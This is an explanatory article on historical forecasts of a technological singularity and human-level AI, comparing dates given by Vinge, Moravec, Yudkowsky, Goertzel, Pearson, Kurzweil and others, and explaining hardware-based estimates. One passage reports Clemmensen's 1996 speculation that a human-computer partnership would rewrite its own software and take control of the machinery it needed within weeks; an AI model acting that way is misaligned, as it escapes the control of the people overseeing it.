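# Forecasts of a technological singularity by the late 2010s, and what they said about wealth and jobs

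## What did forecasters mean by a singularity and by true AI?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress so fast that earlier expectations about the future no longer hold. Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer, set out the idea in a 1993 essay. Around that time, a small group of writers, roboticists and futurists tried to predict when the singularity, or the machines that would bring it about, would arrive, and some chose years between 2015 and 2020. Some also expected enormous wealth and the end of most paid work to follow.

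Forecasters' dates are hard to compare because people who seemed to agree were often predicting different things. A forecast might be about the speed of computers, the arrival of a machine that thinks as well as a person, or the upheaval such a machine would cause. Writers of the time called the thinking machine "true", "real" or "strong" AI. A plainer term is human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

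### Good's intelligence explosion

The argument behind most of these forecasts comes from the mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

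The argument starts from a machine that already far surpasses people, and Good used costs to argue that such a machine could be reached. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no reason to build a machine with a man's intelligence, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary ability would be a poor investment, but thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. Good (1962) had made the same point in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He suggested that the main problem was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A baby's intelligence would cost many times more, and a baby Newton's would add only a small percentage to that.

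These ratios were guesses. If they are right, human-level AI and superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field) will arrive almost together, and forecasters can use one date for both. If machines stall near the human level, the two need separate dates. Good acknowledged in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely.

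Wealth and redundancy were part of the idea from the beginning. A fellow economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good proposed that the machine would be worth a million times as much, "a megakeynes", or 10<sup>17</sup> pounds. He added that he was unsure whether this value would be positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant.

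Forecasters still use Good's term "intelligence explosion", though the dates he predicted have passed. In November 2026, jefftk reported in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that an intelligence explosion would start in 2027.

### From Ulam's word to Vinge's definition

The word "singularity" has a separate history. Mathematicians use it for a point at which a function stops behaving as it does elsewhere, as 1/x does at zero. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), an obituary of his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology. Ulam wrote that the pace of change seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. That sentence is the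 only evidence for counting von Neumann among the people who predicted an AI singularity, and doing so reads a great deal into it. It gives no date and does not mention thinking machines, and Ulam presented it as the gist of a conversation, not as a direct quotation.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, combined Ulam's word "singularity" with Good's mechanism. He noted that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, but wrote, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." He argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can test "what ifs" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at far higher speeds would open a similar gap between themselves and us, and they would presumably use some of that speed to create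 still more intelligent minds.

Vinge thought that without superhuman intelligence, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. So an economic boom, however large, is not a singularity in his sense.

In a talk to a conference of computing professionals, Vinge (2005) used "singularity" to mean a profound change in the rules, after which what follows is harder to predict than the results of earlier technology were. He said that no quantity need become infinite, though the word can suggest this.

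Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Only the first is AI as people usually understand it. Vinge grouped the work on networks and interfaces under the name intelligence amplification, and he thought it was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. He thought the internet was progressing fastest of the projects he listed and might bring about the singularity first.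 His range of dates, 2005 to 2030, therefore covers more than the arrival of human-level AI.

### How a date for one thing becomes a date for another

Hardware parity is a lower threshold than human-level AI. A computer reaches it when it performs as many operations per second as a human brain is estimated to perform, but it would still need the right software to match human intelligence. Vinge thought it was probably foolish to expect human-level AI before parity. He also expected the software to take many false starts, so that self-aware machines would come only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain.

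The forecasts of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, show how the date of sufficiently powerful hardware gets confused with the date of human-level AI. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec projected that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough power for a humanlike machine before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. By 1999 he was also giving 2040 as the year by which machines would reach human levels of intelligence. That November, a contributor to the Extropians mailing list compared these dates and concluded that in about ten years Moravec had pushed back the achievement of AI by ten to thirty years, a remark Brian Atkins (1999) quoted in a reply. The contributor got this figure by subtracting the dates for sufficient computing power from the date for human-level intelligence.

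Moravec had given the 2040 date before 1999. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, included in a collection of old predictions at Elon University, he said that by 2040 we could have robots as smart as we are. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list of questions for an interview with him, treats cheap computing power by the 2030s and human-level AI by roughly 2040 as separate forecasts.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, pointed to a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech that had cost about six million dollars and ran at over ten trillion operations per second, the figure he had used for the whole brain in 1988. The "before 2010" forecast therefore came true years early if it was about supercomputers, but it would have failed if it meant human-level AI.

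Moravec is partly to blame for the confusion. He opened that same note by promising to explain how his expectations for "human level robotic intelligence" had changed, and then gave dates for when sufficient computing power would be available at various prices. He moved from one to the other because he believed computing power was the main thing missing. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought instead that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. If McCarthy was right, hardware forecasts are almost no help in predicting when AI will arrive.

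### Who was making forecasts

People were forecasting human-level AI well before the 1990s, and the early forecasts had proved too optimistic. In a review of past predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) placed the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected researchers to substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1962 Good guessed 1978, but by 1970 he had moved his guess to about 1994, give or take ten years.

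The optimism was more limited than its reputation suggests, though. Muehlhauser found that Herbert Simon's notorious 1960 prediction, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, came with a long list of jobs in which Simon expected people to keep the economic advantage, including some manual work and face-to-face services. When Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, while 42% thought they would take more than fifty.

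After that, most experts stopped naming dates. The boom of the early 1980s had little to do with human-level AI. It was about expert systems, programs that captured a specialist's knowledge of one narrow subject. The published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined include only three individual predictions from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power towards an estimate of the brain's computing power.

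The people who took up the question in the 1990s mostly came from outside academic AI. They discussed the singularity and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, on two mailing lists, Extropy Chat and SL4. Those who weren't on the lists regularly spoke or corresponded with people who were. Muehlhauser attributed 18 of the 65 forecasts in the collection to this group. He warned that the collection may overstate the group's importance, because Eliezer Yudkowsky, a regular on the Extropy list, co-founded the organisation whose contractors assembled it. Because the forecasters were in constant contact, their 18 forecasts should count for less than 18 independent opinions.

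### What would count as a hit or a miss

Hardware forecasts are the easiest to check. They specify a speed, a price and a year, and they come true if a machine that fast exists at that price by then, regardless of what anyone manages to do with it. The fair test is the forecaster's own figure, because people disagree widely about what speed would match a brain's. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge described, some participants estimated that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others suspected they fell short by a factor of as much as ten billion.

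To fulfil a forecast of human-level AI, a machine must have broad abilities, so a program that beats everyone at chess, or at any other single task, does not count. In 1962 Good described how machines might fall short of human-level AI. They would be "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information, and able to translate languages and to write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would be uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He expected even these machines to transform scientific research and trade.

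Superintelligence requires the same breadth and performance far above the best people, so a machine that only equals a competent professional falls short. Speed complicates the test. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs much faster and "strong superhumanity" for one that differs in kind, because a thousand years of a dog's thinking might never add up to one human insight. A forecaster who predicted superintelligence without saying which kind could claim to be right if only the weak kind, the easier one, arrived.

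The singularity requires an intelligence greater than human, reached by any of Vinge's four routes, that drives progress so fast that earlier expectations become useless. Very capable machines in a world that changes at its usual speed would not fulfil the forecast. Vinge allowed for a "soft takeoff" lasting years as well as a "hard" one lasting days or hours, and in a soft one people could argue for a long time about whether it had begun. He wrote in 1993 that if the singularity was not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could no longer automate the design work that kept it rising.

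Claims about wealth and jobs need to be tested separately from the claim that a singularity would occur, because forecasters expected these effects at different times. Good expected unemployment after the great machines had arrived and designed cheap robots. Vinge expected it beforehand, as a symptom of the approaching singularity, with automation taking higher and higher-level jobs. Technological unemployment could therefore occur or fail to occur on Vinge's timetable whether or not a singularity followed.

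Some dates were targets or conditional forecasts rather than plain predictions. A target date is when someone hopes to bring the event about, so missing it reflects more on the project than on anyone's foresight. A conditional forecast applies only if its condition is met. By his own account, Moravec estimated in 1974 that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble enough computing power for a trillion operations per second, then his estimate for the brain, in about ten years and for a few billion dollars. Nobody funded the effort, so the passing of 1984 neither confirmed nor refuted the forecast.

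## Who expected it by the late 2010s, and what exactly did they say?

Very few people predicted a singularity by the late 2010s. The clearest case is Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who in 2006 talked about reaching one in ten years, though he attached a condition. Most other forecasters linked with the late 2010s either gave a wide range that included those years or predicted something less than a singularity.

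AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* has 21 entries from 1970 to 2015, nearly all by people who gave reasons for their views on when human-level AI would arrive. No entry gives a year from 2015 to 2020 as the likeliest. David Waltz named 2017 as the date for sufficiently powerful hardware, but he thought human-level AI might take another twenty years. In 2007 the writer Kevin Kelly gathered all the singularity predictions he could find for *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog The Technium, and gave the average date as 2040.

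People who followed the subject closely sometimes had a different impression. In October 2001 Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, told the Extropians list that most "mainstream" projections fell between 2020 and 2050, but that the newer ones seemed closer, at 2015 to 2020. He didn't say whose projections he meant. He was replying to a list member who expected to wait about fifty years. His message survives in a reply by Yudkowsky.

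Another regular, Hal Finney, reported in March 2002 on a claim he had set up in 1996 to estimate when a certain prize would be awarded. The estimate had moved from around 2030 to 2018, though it was for the prize and not for a singularity. Expectations in this circle seem to have shifted towards the late 2010s around the turn of the century, but there is little evidence for this.

### Vinge: 2005 to 2030

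Vinge gave more than one date in his 1993 essay. In the abstract, he wrote that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, so by 2023, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Later in the essay, he said he believed greater-than-human intelligence itself would appear in that time. He noted the writer Charles Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. To keep his own forecast from always being thirty years away, Vinge gave specific years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

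The only reason to count Vinge among people who expected a singularity in the late 2010s is that the middle of that range falls between 2017 and 2018. He did not name a midpoint, suggest that the middle years were likelier than the others, or say how surprised he would be by a date outside the range. The only time he used a single figure, it pointed to about 2013. He wrote that he would sometimes be more comfortable looking at these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty". This is more a figure of speech than a forecast, but he offered even less support for 2017.

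The AI Impacts list also includes a 1985 forecast by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. He allowed one to fifty years for a general theory of intelligence, then ten or fifteen more for a machine with general problem-solving ability close to that of a person in some technical professions. Those figures allow any year from 1996 to 2050, so it would be misleading to treat the midpoint, 2023, as his prediction.

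Vinge's range also depends on a singularity being possible. He admitted that it might never happen if single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, or if the philosophical arguments against thinking machines were right. But he thought that if a singularity could happen, it would, even if every government understood the threat and feared it, because the competitive advantage of each advance in automation was too great to give up. Later forecasters were more inclined to make their predictions conditional on money and effort.

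### Clemmensen: no later than 2006

Clemmensen himself expected a singularity much earlier than the "mainstream" dates he described. In *Re-introducing Dan Clemmensen* (2001), he told the Extropians list that in 1996 he had predicted a singularity no later than 2006, and that he still expected it by then. He also recalled telling another member that people should disregard any prediction made more than a year in advance.

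Clemmensen (1996), in *Paths to the Singularity*, put the event only "at some point in the near future", so the year attributed to him comes from elsewhere. He expected the first superhuman intelligence to be a partnership between one or more people and the computers on the internet. The people would set goals and recognise patterns, while the computers stored, retrieved and calculated.

Clemmensen thought existing hardware was probably good enough, with a joystick and a microphone for the human partner. The hard part was software that could turn masses of data into a moving picture a person could steer through. He expected that once the human-computer partnership was slightly better at technical invention than the cleverest human, it would rewrite its own software and make full use of the internet's computers within a few hours. It would control the machinery it needed within three weeks.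 His date was therefore for a singularity in Vinge's sense, reached by joining people to computers. He thought AI research still had major gaps to fill before a computer could get there alone.

By January 2002 Clemmensen was calling his date "arbitrary". He concluded, "2006 is a guess, but it is not completely ridiculous." He argued that most people would not notice exponential change until the singularity was almost upon them, and that a single breakthrough might bring it about without warning. On that view, the lack of signs in 2002 was no evidence against 2006. The forecast failed when 2006 ended without a singularity. Hardly anyone else seems to have shared it. Yudkowsky wrote that Clemmensen was the only person he knew of who predicted that year.

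### Yudkowsky's many dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecasts are harder to cite correctly because between 1996 and 2002 he gave hopes, targets, best guesses and outer limits, and readers have often confused them. Kelly's chart of singularity predictions, for example, lists his prediction as 2005, but Yudkowsky gave that year as one he hoped for and as the early end of a range.

Eliezer Yudkowsky was seventeen when he wrote the first version of his essay *Staring into the Singularity*, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates to November 1996. He imagined AIs taking over the work of making computers faster and calculated that a singularity would follow in 2021. The blogger Laurel Papworth quotes the passage, in which he adds, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner."

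The figure of 2021 may not have been Yudkowsky's first answer. He revised the essay, and AI Impacts took the number from version 1.2.5. In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger, who had been reading Yudkowsky's web articles, remembered the date as 2035 at first and then 2025, and Yudkowsky did not correct him.

By September 1999 Yudkowsky was also using the year 2020. When another list member asked where it came from, he replied that it was how long he thought AI researchers would need to "think their way out of a cardboard box" if he was not in charge. He had labelled the figure "CRNS", for "Current Rate No Singularity", meaning that it assumed other people's AI research would continue at its existing pace. He added that he would like to have it done by 2005.

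Several of his best-known dates are targets. In October 1999 he wrote *&gt;H: The Next 100 Months*, a timeline of what he hoped would happen, in the form of invented news items. In July 2007, a body called the Singularity Institute announces that it is testing an AI. A "seed" AI, one able to improve itself, starts running on January 8, 2008. The institute did not exist until July 2000, when he helped found it.

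Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set the target at 2010, "with 2005 being preferable". He wrote that he was describing how to change the future, not projecting its course, and that 2010 was "not the most likely date" but the probable deadline for finishing before more destructive technologies arrived, above all nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom. His announcement of the plan, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), made the target conditional on work starting soon. Elsewhere he said that he would have a reasonable chance of reaching 2005 if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year, which nobody did.

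Yudkowsky's actual forecasts date mostly from 2001 and early 2002. In January 2001 he gave 2008 as the date, mainly because he now thought he knew how to build the AI himself. He still allowed for anything up to 2020, but 2025 now seemed to him "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity". Samantha Atkins, another list member, asked him where the project plan and the funding were. He answered that he had only said he thought he knew how to do it. The institute still had to get its tax-exempt status, finish a design that engineers could work from, raise the money and hire the engineers.

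That October Yudkowsky described his estimate as a curve that peaked at 2008 to 2010 and fell below 5% at 2005 and 2020, assuming that the Singularity Institute existed and the world went on more or less as usual. The next day he wrote that the years 2005 to 2020 held 90% of the probability. The two statements are consistent if "below 5%" means the chance of a singularity before 2005 and, separately, the chance of one after 2020. On that reading, he was about 95% confident that it would come by 2020, provided that there was no nuclear war and no "Butlerian Jihad", the revolt against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. He would extend the range to 2025 if there were no organised effort to bring a singularity about.

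Yudkowsky called it "absurd" to project a singularity in 2050, writing, "If it happens in 2050, it doesn't happen." In July 2001 he had been willing to use the phrase "cast-iron guarantee" for his view that matters would be settled by 2030. He said he felt no anxiety about looking like an idiot in thirty years, and wrote, "If I'm wrong, I'm wrong." He argued that people who feared embarrassment would choose distant dates and then plan for the wrong decade.

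Yudkowsky gave much the same figures elsewhere. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical essay about his record, quotes a 2001 line in which he expected his team's AI to "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, most likely in 2008 or 2010. In January 2002 he again gave a range of 2005 to 2020, but considered 2008 to 2015 more likely. He later explained that he got the wider range by taking his real guess, 2008 to 2015, and moving both ends outward until a singularity outside the range no longer seemed very likely.

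The late 2010s were the end of the range Yudkowsky forecast, and his best guess was about ten years earlier. Citing him as predicting a singularity "by 2020" correctly gives his latest date, but makes him sound more cautious than he was.

Yudkowsky has since disowned everything he wrote before 2003. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which openly sets out to collect his worst predictions, he has explained at length why he took so long to worry about the dangers of AI but has not addressed his overconfident dates. He has, however, rejected the method behind the earliest date, 2021. The blogger pinouchon (2016), in *yudkowsky disagreement with kurzweil*, quotes an interview in which Yudkowsky said, "I don't think you can time AI with Moore's Law." Moore's Law is the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, and the 2021 calculation depended on a similar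 doubling.

### Goertzel and Voss: ten years, with effort or without

Goertzel's forecast is the only one in this group that puts a singularity itself in the late 2010s. He gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", meaning one that turns out well for people. He has dated the talk to both 2006 and 2007, so the ten years ended in either 2016 or 2017. A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he told the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the subject, that he now had just seven years left, which would mean 2016.

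The blogger also noted that the ten-year estimate applied only "if we really tried". Goertzel ended the 2009 talk by saying that the work needed money and C++ programmers. If the ten years were to start only with a serious effort, they had hardly begun by then. Yet Goertzel had already subtracted three years, which makes sense only if he treated the condition as met. It is therefore debatable whether he should be held to 2016.

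Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur, attached no such condition in AI Impacts' summary of his 2007 talk *Increased Intelligence, Improved Life*. He expected human-level AI in less than ten years (by 2017) and probably in less than five (by 2012). He thought that other researchers were taking unnecessarily difficult routes and that shortcuts probably existed. Like Yudkowsky, he expected success before the late 2010s began. Because he was predicting human-level AI, his forecast could have come true without a singularity.

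### Pearson's dates for the press

In May 2005, Engadget's *Pearson sees downloaded brains in our future* reported that Ian Pearson, the futurologist of the telephone company BT, expected conscious computers with "superhuman levels of intelligence" by 2020. He expected them to have emotions, so a computer flying an aeroplane might be more afraid of crashing than its passengers were. He thought it would be possible to copy a human brain onto a supercomputer by about 2050, but that ordinary people would not be able to afford it until 2075 or 2080.

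In September 2006 Slashdot's *BT Futurologist On Smart Yogurt and the $7 PC* (2006) summarised another interview, in which Pearson expected the first computers as smart as people by 2015. He also expected human programmers to become unnecessary around that time. The forecasts in the two interviews are compatible, since human-level machines would arrive in 2015 and superhuman ones five years later. Both reports are second-hand, and neither gives his full wording or any probability.

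They are harder to reconcile with Pearson's work for his employer. The technology timeline he co-edited for BT put robots mentally superior to people in the 2030s, at least ten years after the date he had given for superhuman computers. Robots also need bodies, which might explain some of the gap, but a superhuman computer would already be mentally superior. It seems more likely that Pearson gave earlier dates when he talked to the press. According to an excerpt from the 2006 interview that a reader copied into the Slashdot discussion, he called one of his points "deliberately provocative". He also said that the AI field was split over whether such machines were achievable, and put himself among the 30% to 40% who saw nothing magical about the human brain.

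An anonymous commenter on a discussion site, who said he had worked in the AI department of BT's research laboratories, called Pearson "a constant embarassment to us". The comment is weak evidence about anyone's judgement, but it is a reason not to treat Pearson's dates as the considered view of BT's AI researchers.

Pearson did not predict a singularity in either of these reports. Conscious, superhuman computers would meet only half of Vinge's definition. The other half is runaway progress, and if that had begun in 2020, people would probably not have to wait until 2050 to copy a brain.

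### Forecasters who chose later dates

Some of the best-known forecasters of the period gave later dates, including some who expected just as large a change. In 1993, the year of Vinge's essay, a writer named Eder argued for a singularity in 2035. According to AI Impacts, he derived that date separately from the growth of computing power and the growth of the human population.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 1997 that it was plausible to expect superintelligence in the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033. In 2008 he added that he did not think the probability was more than half. In 2000 he made a more modest case, that people should take seriously the prospect of human-level AI before 2050. Kelly's chart lists Bostrom under 2004, which matches none of these views. By placing Bostrom at 2004 and Yudkowsky at 2005, Kelly made the group appear to expect a singularity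 sooner than it did.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave separate dates for human-level AI and the singularity, which makes his forecasts easier to check than most. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI for 2029, and he has stood by that date since. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by then an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do". He expects the singularity in 2045, when people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

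Kurzweil's 2045 is not directly comparable with Vinge's range, because the two men used "singularity" for different stages of the process. Vinge's singularity begins once greater-than-human intelligence is driving progress, while Kurzweil's requires intelligence to grow a billionfold, which would happen well after machines became somewhat cleverer than people. If machines reach the human level in 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, and keep improving, Vinge's singularity could come many years before Kurzweil's. The sixteen years between Kurzweil's two dates also show that, unlike Clemmensen, he did not expect human-level AI to transform everything overnight.

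Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted in 2009 that human-level AI would arrive in 2028 "in expectation", as AI Impacts puts it, and he still agreed with this in 2012. The phrase means that 2028 was the average of all the dates he thought possible, weighted by how probable he thought each one was. A small chance of a very long delay makes such an average later, so the year a forecaster thinks most likely may be earlier than the average.

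Legg and Goertzel both worked on AI, and Legg made his forecast in the same year that Goertzel was giving a timeline of seven years. Goertzel thought 2016 was achievable with a determined effort, while 2028 was the year Legg expected on average.

### The forecasts side by side

The table lists the forecasts in the order they were made. A dash marks a forecast for which we have no stated condition or level of confidence.

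| Forecaster | Made in | Date given | Kind of claim | Condition | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waltz | 1988 | 2017 | Sufficient hardware, with human-level AI perhaps twenty years later | — | — |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence, by any route | That such minds are possible | Would be "surprised" by a date outside the range |
| Eder | 1993 | 2035 | Singularity | — | — |
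| Clemmensen | 1996 | By 2006 | Singularity, through people and computers working together | — | "A guess" |
| Yudkowsky | 1996, later revised | 2021 | Singularity, by calculation | Computing speed keeps doubling | — |
| Bostrom | 1997 | By about 2033 | Superintelligence | — | "Plausible"; in 2008, no more than half |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | 2020 | AI built by other researchers | Existing rate of progress | — |
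| Yudkowsky | 1999 | 2010, preferably 2005 | Target date | An early start | "Not the most likely date" |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | 2005 to 2020, peaking at 2008 to 2010 | Singularity | No nuclear war or revolt against machines; the Singularity Institute exists | About 90% for the whole range |
| Yudkowsky | 2002 | 2005 to 2020, more likely 2008 to 2015 | Singularity | — | — |
| Pearson | 2005 | 2020 | Conscious, superhuman computers | — | — |
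| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2029 | Human-level AI | — | — |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2045 | Singularity, in his own sense | — | — |
| Pearson | 2006 | 2015 | Human-level AI | — | — |
| Goertzel | 2006 or 2007 | 2016 or 2017 | Singularity | "If we really tried" | — |
| Voss | 2007 | By 2017 | Human-level AI | — | Probably by 2012 |
| Legg | 2009 | 2028 | Human-level AI | — | An average over possible dates |

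## How was a date worked out from computing power?

At least twelve of the 21 analyses on AI Impacts' list rely partly on the growth of computing power. The calculation uses three numbers: the computing speed needed to do the brain's work, the speed a given sum buys now, and the time that speed takes to double. If the brain's work takes B operations per second, the sum buys C today, and the doubling time is T years, the sum will buy the necessary hardware in T × log<sub>2</sub>(B/C) years. The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from C to B.

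This gives a date when hardware will match the brain's processing power, but a forecaster who wants a date for AI must also account for software. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) made a case for expecting superintelligence by about 2033. He compared estimates of the brain's processing power, asked when hardware would reach them, and then looked at ways of creating the software.

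### From the retina to the whole brain

The best-known estimate of the brain's computing power comes from Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood fairly well what it did, and robot builders had written programs that did something similar.

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one signals edges or movement in a small patch of the image. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, so it makes about 10 million detections a second.
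2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
3. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching it therefore takes about 100 million MIPS, which is 100 trillion instructions a second.

Moravec estimated the computing power an efficient program would need to do the brain's job. His figure works out to 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second, but he thought it was enough to imitate what neurons do together in groups of about a thousand.

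The third step is the weakest, because nobody knew whether the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) called it "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". There he worked by weight and in very round numbers, assuming about 50,000 MIPS per gram, or 75 million MIPS for a 1,500-gram brain. He also raised his allowance for each detection from 100 instructions to "a few hundred", which should have doubled or tripled the total, but he left it at almost 100 million MIPS.

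Moravec offered two checks in the 1998 paper. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one. At chess, Deep Blue was therefore equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, so the close match seemed to support the estimate. But the check could only have exposed a very large error, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. The thirtieth comes from dividing Deep Blue's figure by the brain estimate, and a tenth or a three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

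The other check used memory. Computers have tended to have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which fits Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS. The match depends on the figure of one byte per synapse, which Moravec simply assumed.

### How the estimate moved

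Moravec had already raised his estimate twice. He recalled in 2004 that in the early 1970s he had arrived at about one trillion operations a second by comparing switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits. For *Mind Children* in 1988, he started from the retina and got 10 trillion. In the late 1990s he got 100 trillion.

The last increase came from a change in how he scaled up from the retina, which he still thought was equivalent to a billion operations a second. He had scaled up by the number of neurons in 1988, but in the 1990s he used volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. By the figures in his 1998 paper, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, so counting neurons would give only one trillion operations a second, a hundredth of the estimate from volume. (He must have counted somewhat differently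 in 1988 to get 10 trillion.) Volume is the better guide only if a larger neuron does proportionately more computing, and the 1998 paper gives no evidence that it does.

If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a tenfold increase in the estimate should have delayed the date by about five years. But Moravec's date for a $1,000 personal computer stayed at about 2030, because his price data from the 1990s showed costs falling faster than before. Two large revisions happened to cancel out, so the unchanged date is little reason to trust the forecast.

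### A supercomputer before 2010, a personal computer by 2030

In *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated when computers would be powerful enough for human-level AI. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that level before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030, assuming that costs kept falling at the same rate. People often cite 2010 as his prediction for human-level AI itself, but it was his date for the hardware. The book also speaks of human equivalence in forty years, or about 2028, which fits his date for the personal computer and not the one for the supercomputer.

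The two dates are twenty years apart only because the machines differ in price. The supercomputer costs ten thousand times as much, a difference of 13.3 doublings, or one every eighteen months over twenty years. In his 2004 note, Moravec misremembered which price went with which date, describing the 1988 forecast as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030.

Moravec did not expect the first sufficiently powerful machines to produce AI. In 1998 the largest supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and could do a few million MIPS, and he expected their successors to be more than powerful enough within a decade. But he asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to develop one artificial human when millions of inexpensive real ones were available. Their owners needed the supercomputers for physical simulations that nothing cheaper could do. Humanlike machines would make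 economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

Moravec learned from the history of AI to look at which computers researchers could afford. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he described how they went from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Budgets shrank about as fast as computing got cheaper, so from 1960 to 1990 a typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS, which he compared to the brainpower of an insect. On this view, the field's slow start was a poor guide to its future. After 1990, AI programs began to get more computing power, and machines were soon reading text, recognising speech and driving across the country.

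His evidence that ability follows computing power came mostly from robot vision. One MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a complex grey patch, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. He expected 1,000 MIPS to give a robot a coarse sense of the space around it and 10,000 MIPS to let it find objects in clutter. His evidence went no further than 10,000 MIPS, and his estimate for the brain was ten thousand times higher.

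Moravec had made earlier hardware forecasts that failed. According to AI Impacts, he projected in 1978 that hardware equivalent to a human brain would be cheaply available in ten years, and that machines able to think as well as people would begin to appear then if software kept pace. In 2004 he recalled having been more cautious at the end of the 1970s, expecting a supercomputer to have enough power in about twenty years if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did.

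### Waltz's 2017

David Waltz's date for sufficient hardware falls in the late 2010s, and he based it on the price of memory. Waltz was a computer scientist at Brandeis University who also worked for Thinking Machines Corporation, which made the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 parallel processors. In *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines*, Waltz (1988) set a budget of $20 million, which was the price of the most expensive supercomputer of the day and would buy five Connection Machines. Using Jack Schwartz's estimate of the brain's computing power, he calculated that the five together would be four million times too slow.

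DARPA, the US military's research agency, was aiming for a thousandfold increase in computing power over ten years, or a doubling every year. At that rate, a four-million-fold gap would close in 22 years. Waltz allowed about 25 years and gave 2012 as the date.

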